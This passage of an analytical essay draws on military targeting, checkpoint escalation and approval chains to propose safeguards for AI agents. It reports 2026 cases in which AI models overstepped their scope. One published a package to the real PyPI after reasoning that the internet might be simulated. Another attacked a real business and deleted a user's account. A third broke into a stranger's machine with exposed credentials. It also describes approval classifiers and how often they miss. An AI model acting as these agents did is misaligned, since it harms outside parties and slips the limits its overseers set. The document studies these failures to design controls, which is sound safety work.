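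However, people might well have requested this package by name. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, reported that it was called mlflow-ui. MLflow is a widely used tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, and "mlflow ui" is the command that opens its interface. A programmer could easily assume that a package with that name was genuine, and so could an AI coding assistant, since these assistants sometimes invent plausible package names. The model expected the fictional company's staff to request the package, but nothing prevented real programmers from requesting it too.

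The model took neither of two precautions that could have helped confine the effect to the exercise's machines. It could have asked for a private registry that only those machines could reach, or written code that did nothing unless it was running on one of them. The second precaution would have been weaker, because unwanted code would still have run on strangers' computers and the check might have failed.

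When Anthropic questioned the model in a replay, it instead promised that the code would only do reconnaissance. But gathering information can also be harmful, since leaked credentials let the model into a security company's database. An estimate that covered only the package's effects on the machines installing it would have missed that access.

The model then had to estimate how many systems the package would affect. Fifteen systems installed it in less than an hour, and one of those installations led to a further break-in. That makes r about 0.07 and the expected total about 16, so spread from one system to another added little. N was the larger problem, because the count of fifteen included only systems that reacted quickly and depended on PyPI removing the package, which the model did not control. Copies can also survive on other servers after a registry deletes the original. The most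 likely outcome may have been a small number of installations, but the model could not rule out a large number or keep a hospital's computers from being among them.

The last question, about approval, had no good answer. In war, a senior commander may accept some civilian deaths because the law allows incidental harm that is not excessive. A company running a security test has no similar right to accept damage on behalf of strangers. Neither Anthropic nor its contractor, Irregular, could have approved the upload. The owner of every affected computer would have had to agree, and nobody could list all of those owners.

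The agent's beliefs about its intended target therefore cannot justify the upload. The package would be available to everyone else whether the fictional company was simulated, real, or real and fully willing.

An agent that thinks the whole internet is simulated might conclude that there is nobody else to harm, so its estimate would depend on the same bad reasoning as before. To prevent this, the owner can require the agent to count every system that its action would expose if its surroundings were what they appear to be. The military rule similarly has staff count people of unknown status near a target as civilians. Mythos 5 could have met such a requirement from its owner, because it had already recognised that publishing to the real PyPI would be wrong. It needed only to act on that conclusion without deciding whether this PyPI was real.

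If the registry really is simulated, the agent would have to stop until the designers confirmed that only the exercise's machines could reach it, but that delay seems minor.

### Deleting a test database

A method that blocked every destructive action would be of little use, because it would stop an agent from deleting an old test database even when the company had asked for the deletion and a backup existed.

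The agent first checks the database's name and server to confirm that it has the right one, since test and live databases often have nearly identical names. It then looks for anything that depends on the database by checking which programs have connected recently, and finds that only a team of five testers uses it. It also checks that the database has no copies that would pass the deletion on to other systems.

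Next the agent estimates the loss. If the last backup was at 02:00 and the agent deletes the database at 14:00, a mistake would destroy up to 12 hours of test data. If restoring the database took two hours, the five testers would also lose ten working hours in total. The agent could prevent nearly all of the data loss by making a fresh backup first, and most of the delay by waiting until the testers had gone home. The remaining harm would be small and would fall on people who work for the database's owner, and the owner can approve it.

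This estimate has an upper limit because the agent can list everything the deletion would affect. But it still depends on the backup, which may disappear along with the original if both are on the same disk, and may not work if nobody has ever restored it. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to clear a secondary database server but deleted data from the main one. Several of the company's backup methods were not working, and it lost about six hours of data. An agent should therefore restore the backup somewhere else, or find a record of a recent restore, before it counts the deletion as reversible.

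The estimate also shows why "deleting" is too broad a category for a rule. Deleting this database does less harm than publishing the package did, even though publishing sounds less harmful. An owner who required approval for all deletions would interrupt a lot of safe work and might still let the agent publish the package.

### When the target itself is wrong

An estimate of the harm around a target doesn't help if the attacker has chosen the wrong target. In 2015, the Joint Chiefs reworded the first of the five questions because positive identification is not mainly the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. The analyst should confirm that someone has identified the target, but normally relies on that person's work. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs acknowledged that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification.

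This division of labour can hide the worst errors. Staff don't count the people inside a purely military target as civilians. If the target is in fact a school, the estimate may cover the houses next door and omit every child in the building. A small correction to the arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let C be the expected casualties around the target, m the chance that the target is really civilian, and N the number of people inside. If a strike would kill or injure everyone inside, then

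> expected civilian casualties = C + m × N

Suppose staff correctly estimate one casualty nearby, but there is a 5% chance that the building is a school with 20 people in it. The expected number of casualties is then 2, twice what staff would tell the commander. With 200 people inside, the expected number would be 11.

The Claude Opus 4.7 case shows the same weakness with an agent. Most of the harm fell on the business it attacked and that business's users, so even a careful estimate of the damage to other companies could have been low. The agent needed to check whether the business had given permission, which it never had. By contrast, an estimate would have shown that Mythos 5's upload risked too much harm outside the target, even if the intended target had been correct.

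Military lawyers assess whether a target is lawful separately from whether the collateral damage is acceptable. *On Target* (Schmitt and Widmar, 2014) divides an attack into the target, the weapon, how the attack is carried out, the collateral damage and the location. An attack is lawful only if it complies with the rules on all five, so low collateral damage cannot make up for an unlawful target. An agent's software should likewise record separately whether the target is in scope and what harm the action could do outside it, and refuse to proceed if either answer is missing. A combined risk score could let a low estimate of side effects cancel out doubt about permission.

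### Predicted and actual harm

The accuracy of the military's estimates is hard to establish. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, told Defense Daily that predicted and actual collateral damage differ, and that the Pentagon needs statistics on how well its estimation tools work. A Pentagon spokesman replied that civilian casualties have too many causes for statistics on one tool to be practical. The Pentagon also said it regularly updates its estimation method using data on weapons and strikes.

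Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who later investigated airstrikes for the United Nations, said that nobody checks the predicted deaths against the actual ones, because American forces have largely stopped investigating on the ground. He also said that staff used old census figures when he worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, knew of no data showing that the estimates were well calibrated.

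All three are critics of the Pentagon's practice, and the article gives no figures for the size of the error. Still, the Pentagon's reply included no evidence that the predictions match what happens. The estimates are probably better at predicting what a bomb does to a wall than how many people are behind it, since weapons testers can measure the damage directly and analysts often take the number of people from a table.

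Another Defense Daily article quotes the argument that checking and correcting estimates of harm would give commanders more freedom of action where the estimates were too high and protect civilians where they were too low.

Agents would be easier to check if they listed the systems they expected to change before a consequential action, and their software compared that list with the logs afterwards. If one kind of agent often changed things that weren't on its lists, the owner could allow it less freedom until its estimates improved. The comparison would still miss some harm, because an owner's logs don't show what happens on other people's computers. Testers could detect some of that harm in a sealed test environment, where they can see every machine.

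The agent should also have to list the particular systems its action could harm, rather than rate the overall risk. Mythos 5 lowered its probability that PyPI was real when researchers challenged it, and an agent could just as easily change a risk rating from high to low. A list is harder to adjust because someone else can check it for omissions.

### When a limit becomes a permission

A casualty cutoff can also change how commanders behave. Critics worry that they will treat a limit of five as permission to kill five civilians, without asking whether the target justifies killing even one. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, gave Defense Daily a history that lends some support to this view. Gersten said that on the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a military lawyer stopped a drone strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because four unidentified people were nearby,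 and Omar escaped. Central Command later wanted a number agreed in advance, so that a commander whose casualty estimate was below it could tell the lawyers to stand down. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration.

Militaries reply that the number was never meant to decide anything by itself. The Joint Chiefs describe the estimate as one input among several and require commanders to judge separately whether the harm would be excessive. They also say an estimate should not be the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise presents its method as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, went further, arguing that a limit of zero backfires because it prolongs a war and gives the enemy more time to commit atrocities.

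A Pentagon spokesman later told Defense Daily that the department had dropped the cutoff because it found the values neither effective nor useful. Some advocates for civilian protection regretted the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought the cutoff at least forced commanders to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable, and Woods said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to fewer civilian casualties.

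Both sides may be right about different parts of the system. A low limit can restrain strike planners even if their superiors rarely refuse requests to exceed it. Gersten recalled that when he needed a higher limit, Central Command's commander agreed "100 times out of 100". That could mean the referral was a formality, or that officers asked only when they had a strong case.

For an agent, the limit should depend on who would be harmed. An owner can accept damage to their own systems and could, for example, let an agent delete up to ten test records without asking. The limit for damage to outsiders should be zero, because the owner has no right to accept it for them. Deptula's objection to a limit of zero is weak here, because delaying a security test doesn't give an enemy time to kill anyone. Ordinary contact, such as loading a public web page, would not count as damage.

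An agent can still treat the allowance for the owner's own systems as an amount to use up. If it is allowed to delete ten records at a time, it could delete a thousand in a hundred steps, each within the limit. The owner should therefore set a limit for the whole task and have software count the actions of every agent working on it.

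## Acting in graded steps before the irreversible one

Even a careful estimate of harm can be wrong if the target isn't what the attacker thinks it is. Soldiers at a checkpoint must decide how to treat each car before they know who is driving. They start with a small step, watch how the driver responds, then decide whether to do more. This procedure, called escalation of force (EOF), may be the easiest military procedure for an agent to copy, because computers offer many small, reversible steps.

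### From a road sign to a shot

American troops may fire in self-defence when they face a hostile act or hostile intent. *Rules of Engagement* reproduces the 2005 definitions of both terms. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of these. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that would impede the troops' mission. Someone shooting at a checkpoint is plainly committing a hostile act, but someone driving towards it too fast may have hostile intent or may only be in a hurry.

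At a well-built checkpoint, signs, barricades and tyre strips slow an approaching car before a soldier has to do anything. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, sets out the "5 Ss" that soldiers follow if the car keeps coming. They shout, wave or sound a horn, then shine a spotlight or a dazzling laser, then show their weapons. They take a split second to look again, and only then shoot to disable or kill. Graham Phillips, an Army sergeant who served in Iraq, described a finer sequence. His unit would first point a laser at the ground in front of the car, which usually stopped it. If it didn't, they pointed the laser at the windshield, then fired a warning shot to the side, a shot at the engine and finally a shot through the windshield.

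In an older version of the 5 Ss, soldiers would shout, show a weapon, shove, fire a warning shot and then shoot to kill. These steps helped them choose how much force to use against someone they had already judged hostile. The later version helps them find out whether the person is hostile, so it includes a second look. Each step gives the driver a chance to comply and helps the soldier judge the driver's intent.

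The soldier learns more from a car that fails to stop when fewer innocent drivers would miss the warning. Suppose one car in 10,000 carries a bomber who will never stop. If 5% of innocent drivers miss the warning, about 500 of them will drive on for every bomber, so a car that fails to stop has a 0.2% chance of being an attack. If better signs and lighting cut that share to 0.1%, about ten innocent drivers will drive on for every bomber, and the chance rises to about 9%.

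A second warning helps only if it reaches people who missed the first. Shouting again at a driver who has the radio on achieves little, but a tyre strip works on drivers who can't hear or see well.

### Drivers who did not stop

Soldiers told the Harvard clinic about many harmless drivers who had not responded to warnings. Some had never met a checkpoint before or couldn't hear the shots over the radio. Others had faulty brakes, were on the phone, had no glasses or were drunk. One was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. An officer estimated that nine times out of ten, people who came too close "just weren't paying attention".

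Yet soldiers could easily take the same behaviour as deliberate. An Army lawyer described the reasoning to the clinic: if a car keeps speeding after a shot, its driver must have seen the shot, must know the rules and must be breaking them on purpose. Each of these inferences could be wrong. In August 2010, troops fired on two Afghan civilians who had not responded to warnings as they approached a medical evacuation helicopter, killing one and wounding the other. In its press release, the Pentagon said that the two had shown hostile intent but did not say how.

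In the best-known case in Iraq, on the night of March 4, 2005, American soldiers at a temporary roadblock near Baghdad airport fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released. They killed Nicola Calipari, the Italian intelligence officer escorting her. The soldiers said they had used a spotlight, a laser and warning shots. Italian investigators complained that no signs had warned drivers about the roadblock.

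In March 2010, General Stanley McChrystal, then the commander of American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, discussed shootings at checkpoints and from convoys with troops by video. "We've shot an amazing number of people," he said, according to Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*, and to his knowledge none had proved to be a real threat. A longer quotation in Talking Points Memo's *Candor* adds that in nine months no vehicle in these incidents had contained a suicide bomb or weapons, and that many had contained families. *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) put the toll since the previous summer at 30 killed and 80 wounded.

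McChrystal was speaking only of incidents in which troops had hurt someone, so his remark doesn't cover attackers whom the warnings turned away or the many drivers who stopped. But it reflects very badly on the decisions to shoot. If the 110 casualties came from 50 separate shootings, for example, finding no attacker in any of them would suggest, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 6% of such shootings hit one. McChrystal did not blame the soldiers, who had to decide very quickly with little information.

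### What better warnings and orders achieved

US military figures show that civilian deaths in escalation-of-force (EOF) incidents in Iraq fell from about one a day in 2005 to about one a week in early 2006. Over that period, commanders began to investigate the shootings, and units received kits with signs, lights and barriers. The figures don't show how much each change contributed.

The record in Afghanistan is less clear. The UN mission there counted at least 205 civilian deaths in EOF incidents from 2008 to 2013, 7% of the civilian deaths it attributed to US, allied and Afghan government forces. It credited new American guidance with reducing such deaths during 2008. But it counted 41 deaths that year, 36 in 2009 and 45 in 2010, so the improvement was small and did not last. Oppel reported in March 2010 that tighter rules had failed to reduce the shootings.

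The sharpest fall came in 2012, when commanders issued new escalation-of-force procedures and deaths dropped from 38 to 14. Deaths rose to 31 in 2013, and by then Afghan forces were causing most of them. The Harvard clinic suspects that nobody had passed the reforms on to the Afghans. The UN did not adjust these counts for the number of troops or patrols, so part of any fall may reflect fewer encounters.

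NATO's statistics suggested that the problem was how troops assessed threats, not the weapons they used. If so, less lethal weapons would have reduced deaths from these mistakes but not the number of mistakes.

### When self-defence replaces identification

The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the US Army's experience for use in training, recognised two ways to obtain positive identification (PID). Troops could establish that a person belonged to a known enemy group, or recognise a hostile act or hostile intent. The second way didn't require them to know who the person was, so a loose test for hostile intent makes PID loose too.

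The Harvard clinic argues that the American test is too loose. Under the 2005 rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate or instantaneous", a phrase absent from the four previous versions. The rules set no limit on how far ahead an imminent attack can be, and an Army lawyer told the clinic that the American definition, read literally, "almost goes to infinity". NATO's definition requires a threat to be "manifest, instant and overwhelming".

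The rules also give soldiers little help in recognising intent. One sergeant thought the test was whether you feel that you, your men or your equipment are in danger. Eric Montalvo, a Marine lawyer, argued that under such a broad rule troops come to judge people by how they look instead of what they do. In 2013, the Pentagon's lessons-learned office found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, often because troops mistakenly perceived hostile intent.

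In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (2016), Army lawyer Gary Corn traces the confusion to the rules' origin in Cold War guidance for warships, which might have to defend the whole nation. Applied to small units fighting insurgents, the guidance blurred the line between defending oneself and attacking an enemy.

Corn's main example is Michael Behenna, a lieutenant who shot a detainee in Iraq during an unauthorised interrogation. Behenna had been pointing a pistol at the man's head, and he claimed self-defence because the man had lunged for the gun. A military appeals court held that Behenna had lost the right to self-defence by starting the confrontation with an unlawful assault. Thirty-seven retired generals, admirals and other senior officers asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction. Corn thinks their argument shows how widely officers misunderstand the law.

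The military case for a broad rule is that soldiers may die if they wait. A car travelling at 50 miles an hour covers 100 metres in about four and a half seconds, which leaves less than a second for each of the 5 Ss. A bomber only has to get close, so a rule that made soldiers wait until an attack had begun would often be useless. Under the American rules, troops should therefore try to de-escalate if time and circumstances permit, but this "is not required". Corn warns that excessively tight limits can weaken troops' ability to defend themselves.

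The clinic accepts that soldiers must sometimes shoot before they are sure, but it disagrees with the military about how early they may do so and on what evidence. A fair compromise would be to require that the person targeted is able to do serious harm and has shown some intention to do it, as the Pentagon's rules for operations inside the United States suggest. A soldier would still have to guess about a fast car at night, but not about a farmer who merely looked like an insurgent.

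### Steps an agent can take

An agent has more kinds of small steps available than a soldier does. It can inspect something without changing it, for example by reading a log. It can do a dry run, either by listing what a command would change or by running it on a copy. It can place a harmless marker, such as an empty file with an unusual name, and see where it appears. If two servers both show the file, they probably share storage. The agent can also make a change that is easy to reverse, such as disabling an account for an hour before deleting it, or it can ask the owner.

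The agent should choose each step for what it could reveal and record beforehand which result would make it stop. If no result would make the agent stop, the step is part of the attack or the deletion, even if it seems mild.

Anthropic found five points in the PyPI incident where Claude Mythos 5 met signs of the real internet and concluded that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of these steps was harmful in itself. But the model chose them because they were useful for the task, and a step that works equally well in both cases can't help an agent tell which one it is in.

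An agent that moves in steps can still cause harm if it has no condition for stopping. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real website at action 1820 and 433 real users at action 1863, yet about fifty actions later it deleted a user's account. It learned more about whom it was harming with each step, but nothing required it to reconsider before taking the next one.

An agent may also call a step reversible when it isn't. In the incident with the internal research model, the model described taking over exposed cloud infrastructure as "harmless and reversible". Handing control back would not have undone the intrusion, and reading a password can't be undone either. The scope's owner should decide in advance which actions count as reversible. Even for those actions, the agent should have the undo command ready and tested on a copy before it makes the change.

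### Where the comparison with a checkpoint fails

A warning is useful only if somebody can receive it and respond. A program that connects to a database once a month can't read an email saying that the database will soon be deleted, and the people who maintain the program may have left the company. An agent that announces a deletion and hears nothing has therefore learned very little, and it would repeat the checkpoint error if it took silence for consent.

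Soldiers also control the road where they test a driver's reaction, whereas an agent may have no right to test a stranger's system at all. A careless version of the rule might have counted the internal research model's scan of roughly 9,000 targets as "looking first". The scan led to a break-in, in which, according to Anthropic, the model used methods as simple as reading credentials from an exposed debugging page. Reading the page was itself harmful because it held secrets. The scope therefore needs to permit each step separately. When an agent comes across a system outside its scope, it can check its own instructions and configuration or ask the scope's owner, but it should not probe the system to find out more.

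The self-defence exception should not carry over, because an agent that waits usually loses only time, and the decision about how certain it must be already accounts for that delay. Copying the American definitions would be especially dangerous because they include force that impedes the mission. An agent determined to finish its task would see a firewall, a registration check or an administrator who cancels its password as that kind of obstacle, but none of them gives it a reason to act sooner or more aggressively.

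An agent defending a company's network during an attack comes closest to being an exception, because the intruder could steal everything while the agent waits an hour for an answer. But the agent can disconnect the company's own machines, which are in scope and can be reconnected later. It doesn't need to strike back at the computer the attack seems to come from. That computer may belong to another of the intruder's victims, so retaliation could harm a stranger without stopping the attack.

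### Clearing out a database that may be live

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to clear out a database called orders_old. The developer believes nothing has used it since the shop moved to a new system. The scope names the database and permits every step in the table below, so the remaining doubt is whether some program still depends on the database.

| Step | What it could reveal | How to undo it | Go on only if |
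|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the connection logs and the dates of the newest records | Programs that still use the database | Nothing to undo | The logs cover at least 35 days and show only backups and monitoring |
| 2. Restore the latest backup to a sealed machine and run the deletion there | Whether the backup works and whether the command deletes too much | Erase the copy | The command removes exactly what the owner listed |
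| 3. Create an empty table with a unique name, then look for it in the live database | Whether both names lead to the same database, or one copies changes to the other | Remove the empty table and any copy of it | The table has not appeared in the live database after the longest normal copying delay |
| 4. Ask the owner and every team that has used the database what still needs it | Uses that left no trace in the logs, or a legal duty to keep the records | Nothing to undo | A named person from each team replies that nothing does |
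| 5. Make the database read-only for a day, starting at a quiet hour | Programs that still write to it | Allow writing again | No program tries to write |
| 6. Block all access for 35 days | Programs and people that still read from it | Restore access | Nothing fails and nobody asks for the data |
| 7. Take a final backup, test it, then delete the database | Rare uses that every earlier step missed | Restore the final backup | The owner has approved this particular deletion |
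| 8. Delete the final backup after 13 months | Nothing that could still help | Impossible | Nobody has needed the data and the owner approves again |

The agent could ask the teams before reading the logs, but they might only repeat the developer's belief that the database is unused. After reading the logs, it can ask a better question, such as whether a specific program that connected seven weeks ago is still running. Someone who would answer a general question by saying the database is unused may remember the program when they see its name.

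The marker in step 3 must be an empty table, because a fake order in a live database might cause the shop to charge a card or send a parcel. The marker's absence from the live database shows only that changes don't pass from the old database to the live one. A program could still be reading the old one directly.

The waiting times depend on how often programs run. If a program connects once every T days and the agent watches for d days, the chance of seeing it is d ÷ T, capped at 1. For a program that runs every 30 days, an agent has about a 3% chance of seeing it in one day and a 23% chance in a week, and is certain to see it in 35 days. But in 35 days it has less than a 10% chance of seeing a yearly tax report run, so the final backup has to be kept for more than a year.

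System administrators call step 6 a "scream test" because they switch something off and wait to hear who complains. It finds users whom nobody remembered, but only by cutting off their access. It therefore comes after the less disruptive steps, and software should watch for failures and restore access automatically instead of waiting for the agent to notice.

Suppose that in step 5 a forgotten refunds program tries to record a refund and fails. If the shop handles 25 refunds an hour and the software restores write access within five minutes, about two refunds are late. If the agent had deleted the database at once and restoring it had taken two hours, about 50 would have been late, and the shop would have lost any records newer than the last backup. After the failure, the agent should report the program's name to the owner and stop. It should not decide that one small program doesn't matter,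 or rewrite the program so the deletion can go ahead.

These steps take more than five weeks before anything is deleted. That is far too long for a scratch database the agent created that morning, for which the first two steps might be enough. The owner should decide in advance which databases qualify for the short version, because an agent trying to finish quickly could justify skipping the steps most likely to stop it. A nearly full disk may make the deletion seem urgent, but the shop can usually buy more storage while it waits.

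## Getting approval, referring the decision upward, or stopping

In the database example, the agent needs the owner's approval before the final deletion, and it has to stop if a forgotten program turns up. These safeguards work only if someone with the right authority answers the request and the agent can stop. Armed forces try to decide before an operation begins which commander can approve what and who can call off an attack.

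### Who can approve an attack and who can stop one

American rules of engagement pass authority down the chain of command, and each level can hold some of it back. According to *Rules of Engagement*, the president, the secretary of defense and regional commanders reserve certain weapons, tactics and operations, which require approval from one of them. Otherwise, a lower commander can use reasonable force and any available weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it. The casualty cutoff value worked similarly, because only an estimate above it had to go up the chain.

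A commander who finds the rules too tight can ask for more freedom but must explain why the mission needs it. The request goes up the chain of command until it reaches someone with the power to grant it. Any commander along the way can turn it down but can't approve it on that person's behalf. Commanders can tighten the rules for their own troops without asking permission, but they must tell the secretary of defense.

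An agent's user can often forbid an action without having the authority to approve it. A developer can always tell the agent not to delete a database, but if the database belongs to another team, only that team can agree to the deletion. Agents also can't pass on authority they don't have. When one agent gives work to another, its instructions appear where a user's would normally be, so the second agent's task looks fully approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safeguard in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the record still shows that the idea came from an agent and not from the user.

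Stopping an agent's run should require much less authority than approving one. On US Army firing ranges, anyone who sees something unsafe can call a ceasefire, because an unnecessary ceasefire wastes a few minutes, but failing to call a needed one can kill somebody. Similarly, any employee, any monitor, the owner of an affected system and the agent itself should be able to halt a run. Only the scope's owner should be able to restart it.

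### Approval by silence

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft, and the helicopters were carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives. The crew of an AWACS, a radar plane that directs other aircraft, was responsible for warning and controlling both the fighters and the helicopters. Much of what follows comes from *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's inquiry by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress.

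The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area, but the F-15 pilots did not. The day's flight schedule mentioned the helicopters without giving times. The pilots picked up two slow aircraft on radar, queried them electronically and got no consistent friendly reply. The head of the Air Force inquiry blamed the helicopters for using the wrong code. GAO found that he was mistaken, since some of the queries should have produced a reply whatever the code. A later Air Force analysis could not explain why they hadn't.

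The pilots reported the unknown aircraft to the AWACS twice. Its crew had electronic information showing friendly aircraft near that position, but nobody passed it on. Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once, so fast and so far away that he was unlikely to see their markings. The lead pilot announced two "Hinds", a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. An AWACS controller acknowledged this and asked a superior whether he was listening. The superior said yes but gave no instruction. The wingman reported seeing two helicopters but did not tell the lead pilot that he had been unable to identify them. About two minutes after the announcement, the lead pilot fired at one helicopter and then had the wingman fire at the other.

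The airborne command element, an officer on the AWACS, could have stopped the attack. This officer heard the pilots identify the helicopters and began to consider whether Iraq had set a trap, but did not intervene. The officer testified that the pilots had not seemed committed to attacking and that their quick reaction had come as a surprise. The pilots had orders to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to this officer, but did not do so. The inquiry treated the omission as unimportant because the officer was already listening. But officials told GAO that the reporting rule was meant to slow an encounter down while headquarters checked the facts, and that the helicopters had not threatened anyone.

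Everyone involved left the identification to someone or something else. The pilots heard no warning from the controllers, the controllers accepted the pilots' description, the lead pilot heard no doubt from the wingman, and nobody knew why the electronic check had failed. If the pilots had been required to ask the command officer for permission to fire on two particular helicopters, the officer would have had to answer and might well have checked for friendly flights first. Nobody asked, so the attack went ahead without anyone approving or refusing it.

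A former air commander told the inquiry that the command officer had no authority to make decisions, but several people who knew the operation better said the officer did, and GAO agreed with them. About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored a command officer who repeatedly told them to "knock off" an attack on an Iraqi aircraft. The director of operations then told the F-15 squadron's representative that the officer's word was final. Within a day of the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule and defined the AWACS crew's duties more clearly.

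The 2026 security tests had a similar gap. The models relied on Anthropic's statement that they had no internet access, and Anthropic relied on the configuration of its contractor's environment. Nobody had approved an attack on PyPI or the business with the matching name, and nobody was able to refuse one.

An agent should treat silence as a refusal. Unlike a pilot under attack, it can usually wait for an answer. A status message saying that it is about to delete something does not count as a request for approval, even if a person is watching the log. The agent should name the target and its owner, the action, the worst likely effect and the way to undo it, then wait for a reply that covers both that target and that action.

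### Reminders and exits

An agent can only ask for required approval if it keeps track of the requirement. Anthropic tested this on Claude Mythos 5 by replaying the PyPI incident from points near the harmful actions and inserting a message that limited the model to the systems and accounts named in its task. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message was the last thing in its context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but that fell to 55% after one turn, 45% after two and 40% after three.

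Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. All four percentages are multiples of five, so they may come from as few as 20 replays each. In that case, the difference between 55% and 40% would be only three replays and could be chance, but the drop from 90% to 40% is unlikely to be.

Because a scope statement at the top of a prompt is not enough, software should show the agent the relevant part of the scope immediately before each consequential action. It should also require the agent to name the entry that permits the action. Even a fresh reminder failed in one replay in ten, so the software should also block any action that has no entry. Nobody knows yet whether a reminder still works after an agent has seen it a hundred times, which is a reason to save reminders for consequential actions.

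In another experiment, Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions to say that it could end the task with a particular command if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid reason and would face no penalty. Anthropic then replayed the original run, in which the model had discovered that its target was gone and went on to break into a stranger's machine. Each replay started from that discovery, and the model abandoned the task within four turns every time.

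The exit worked less well later on. After the model had taken more than a hundred further actions looking for a way to continue, it was debating whether the internet was real. In replays from that point, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Testers should therefore mention the exit in the original instructions and again whenever the target stops responding.

The new instructions contained a command, a promise and an example of an acceptable reason, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Including all three takes a few sentences. The promise also has to be true, so whoever scores the test must not count a justified stop as a failure.

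If an agent can stop without a penalty, it could give up on tasks that are merely difficult. When Anthropic looked for biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training, invented excuses for giving up accounted for 18.6% of the episodes it flagged. Asking for a reason that someone can check, such as when the target last replied, would catch many of these excuses. If the agent still quits wrongly, the tester loses one run, which is much less harmful than an attack on an outsider.

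An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to use its exit command, but the command was broken. Testers should try the exit command before every run, in the same configuration the agent will use, and confirm that the agent's process ends and its passwords stop working. People also need a separate switch that cuts the agent's network connection, because a fault that breaks the exit command may also break anything else built on the same software. If the exit command fails, the agent should report the failure and take no further consequential actions.

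Stopping suddenly can also do damage, for example halfway through moving a database. An agent that stops should leave a list of what it has changed and what remains unfinished. The owner can decide in advance which changes the agent should reverse before it stops.

### How often people read what they approve

Most products that ask for approval show the user a prompt on screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval by default for every file write and command. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked less often when it launched in July 2025. It asked for confirmation before steps with real-world consequences, such as a purchase, and required the user to watch while it did some sensitive tasks, such as sending email. It was also supposed to refuse some risky tasks, including bank transfers, whatever the user said.

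People approve nearly everything Claude Code asks about. The approval rate was 93% in an earlier Anthropic post and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that people approve without reading. But 62% of users have at some point turned the checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

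A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support a product that replaces such prompts. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Low stakes alone also don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout.

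Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but people seem more willing to think about one substantial question than about the fiftieth small one. An owner could therefore approve a plan that lists every target and every kind of consequential action, and have software refer back only the actions that depart from it. Military commanders delegate for much the same reason, since nobody at headquarters could approve every shot.

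### Letting a second model decide

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for most of its subscribers outside large companies. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit its own project freely, while a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks most other actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a reviewer that relies on the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

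When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If the agent is running where no person can answer, the software rightly shuts it down.

The classifier counts an action as authorised only if the user asked for it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because that job may belong to someone else. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same kind of guess when it attacked a company because of the company's name.

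In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

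On a harder set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated vague consent as approval. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the wingman's report of seeing two helicopters was not good evidence of agreement with the lead F-15 pilot.

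Anthropic then ran auto mode over the transcripts of three of the 2026 incidents. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of how soon a person would have had to decide. It assumes that denials occur at random and that the model doesn't change its behaviour after a denial.

| Model | Actions denied | What the model did after a denial, in a few replays | Actions before a person decides, on average |
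|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried something similar and met another denial | 7 |
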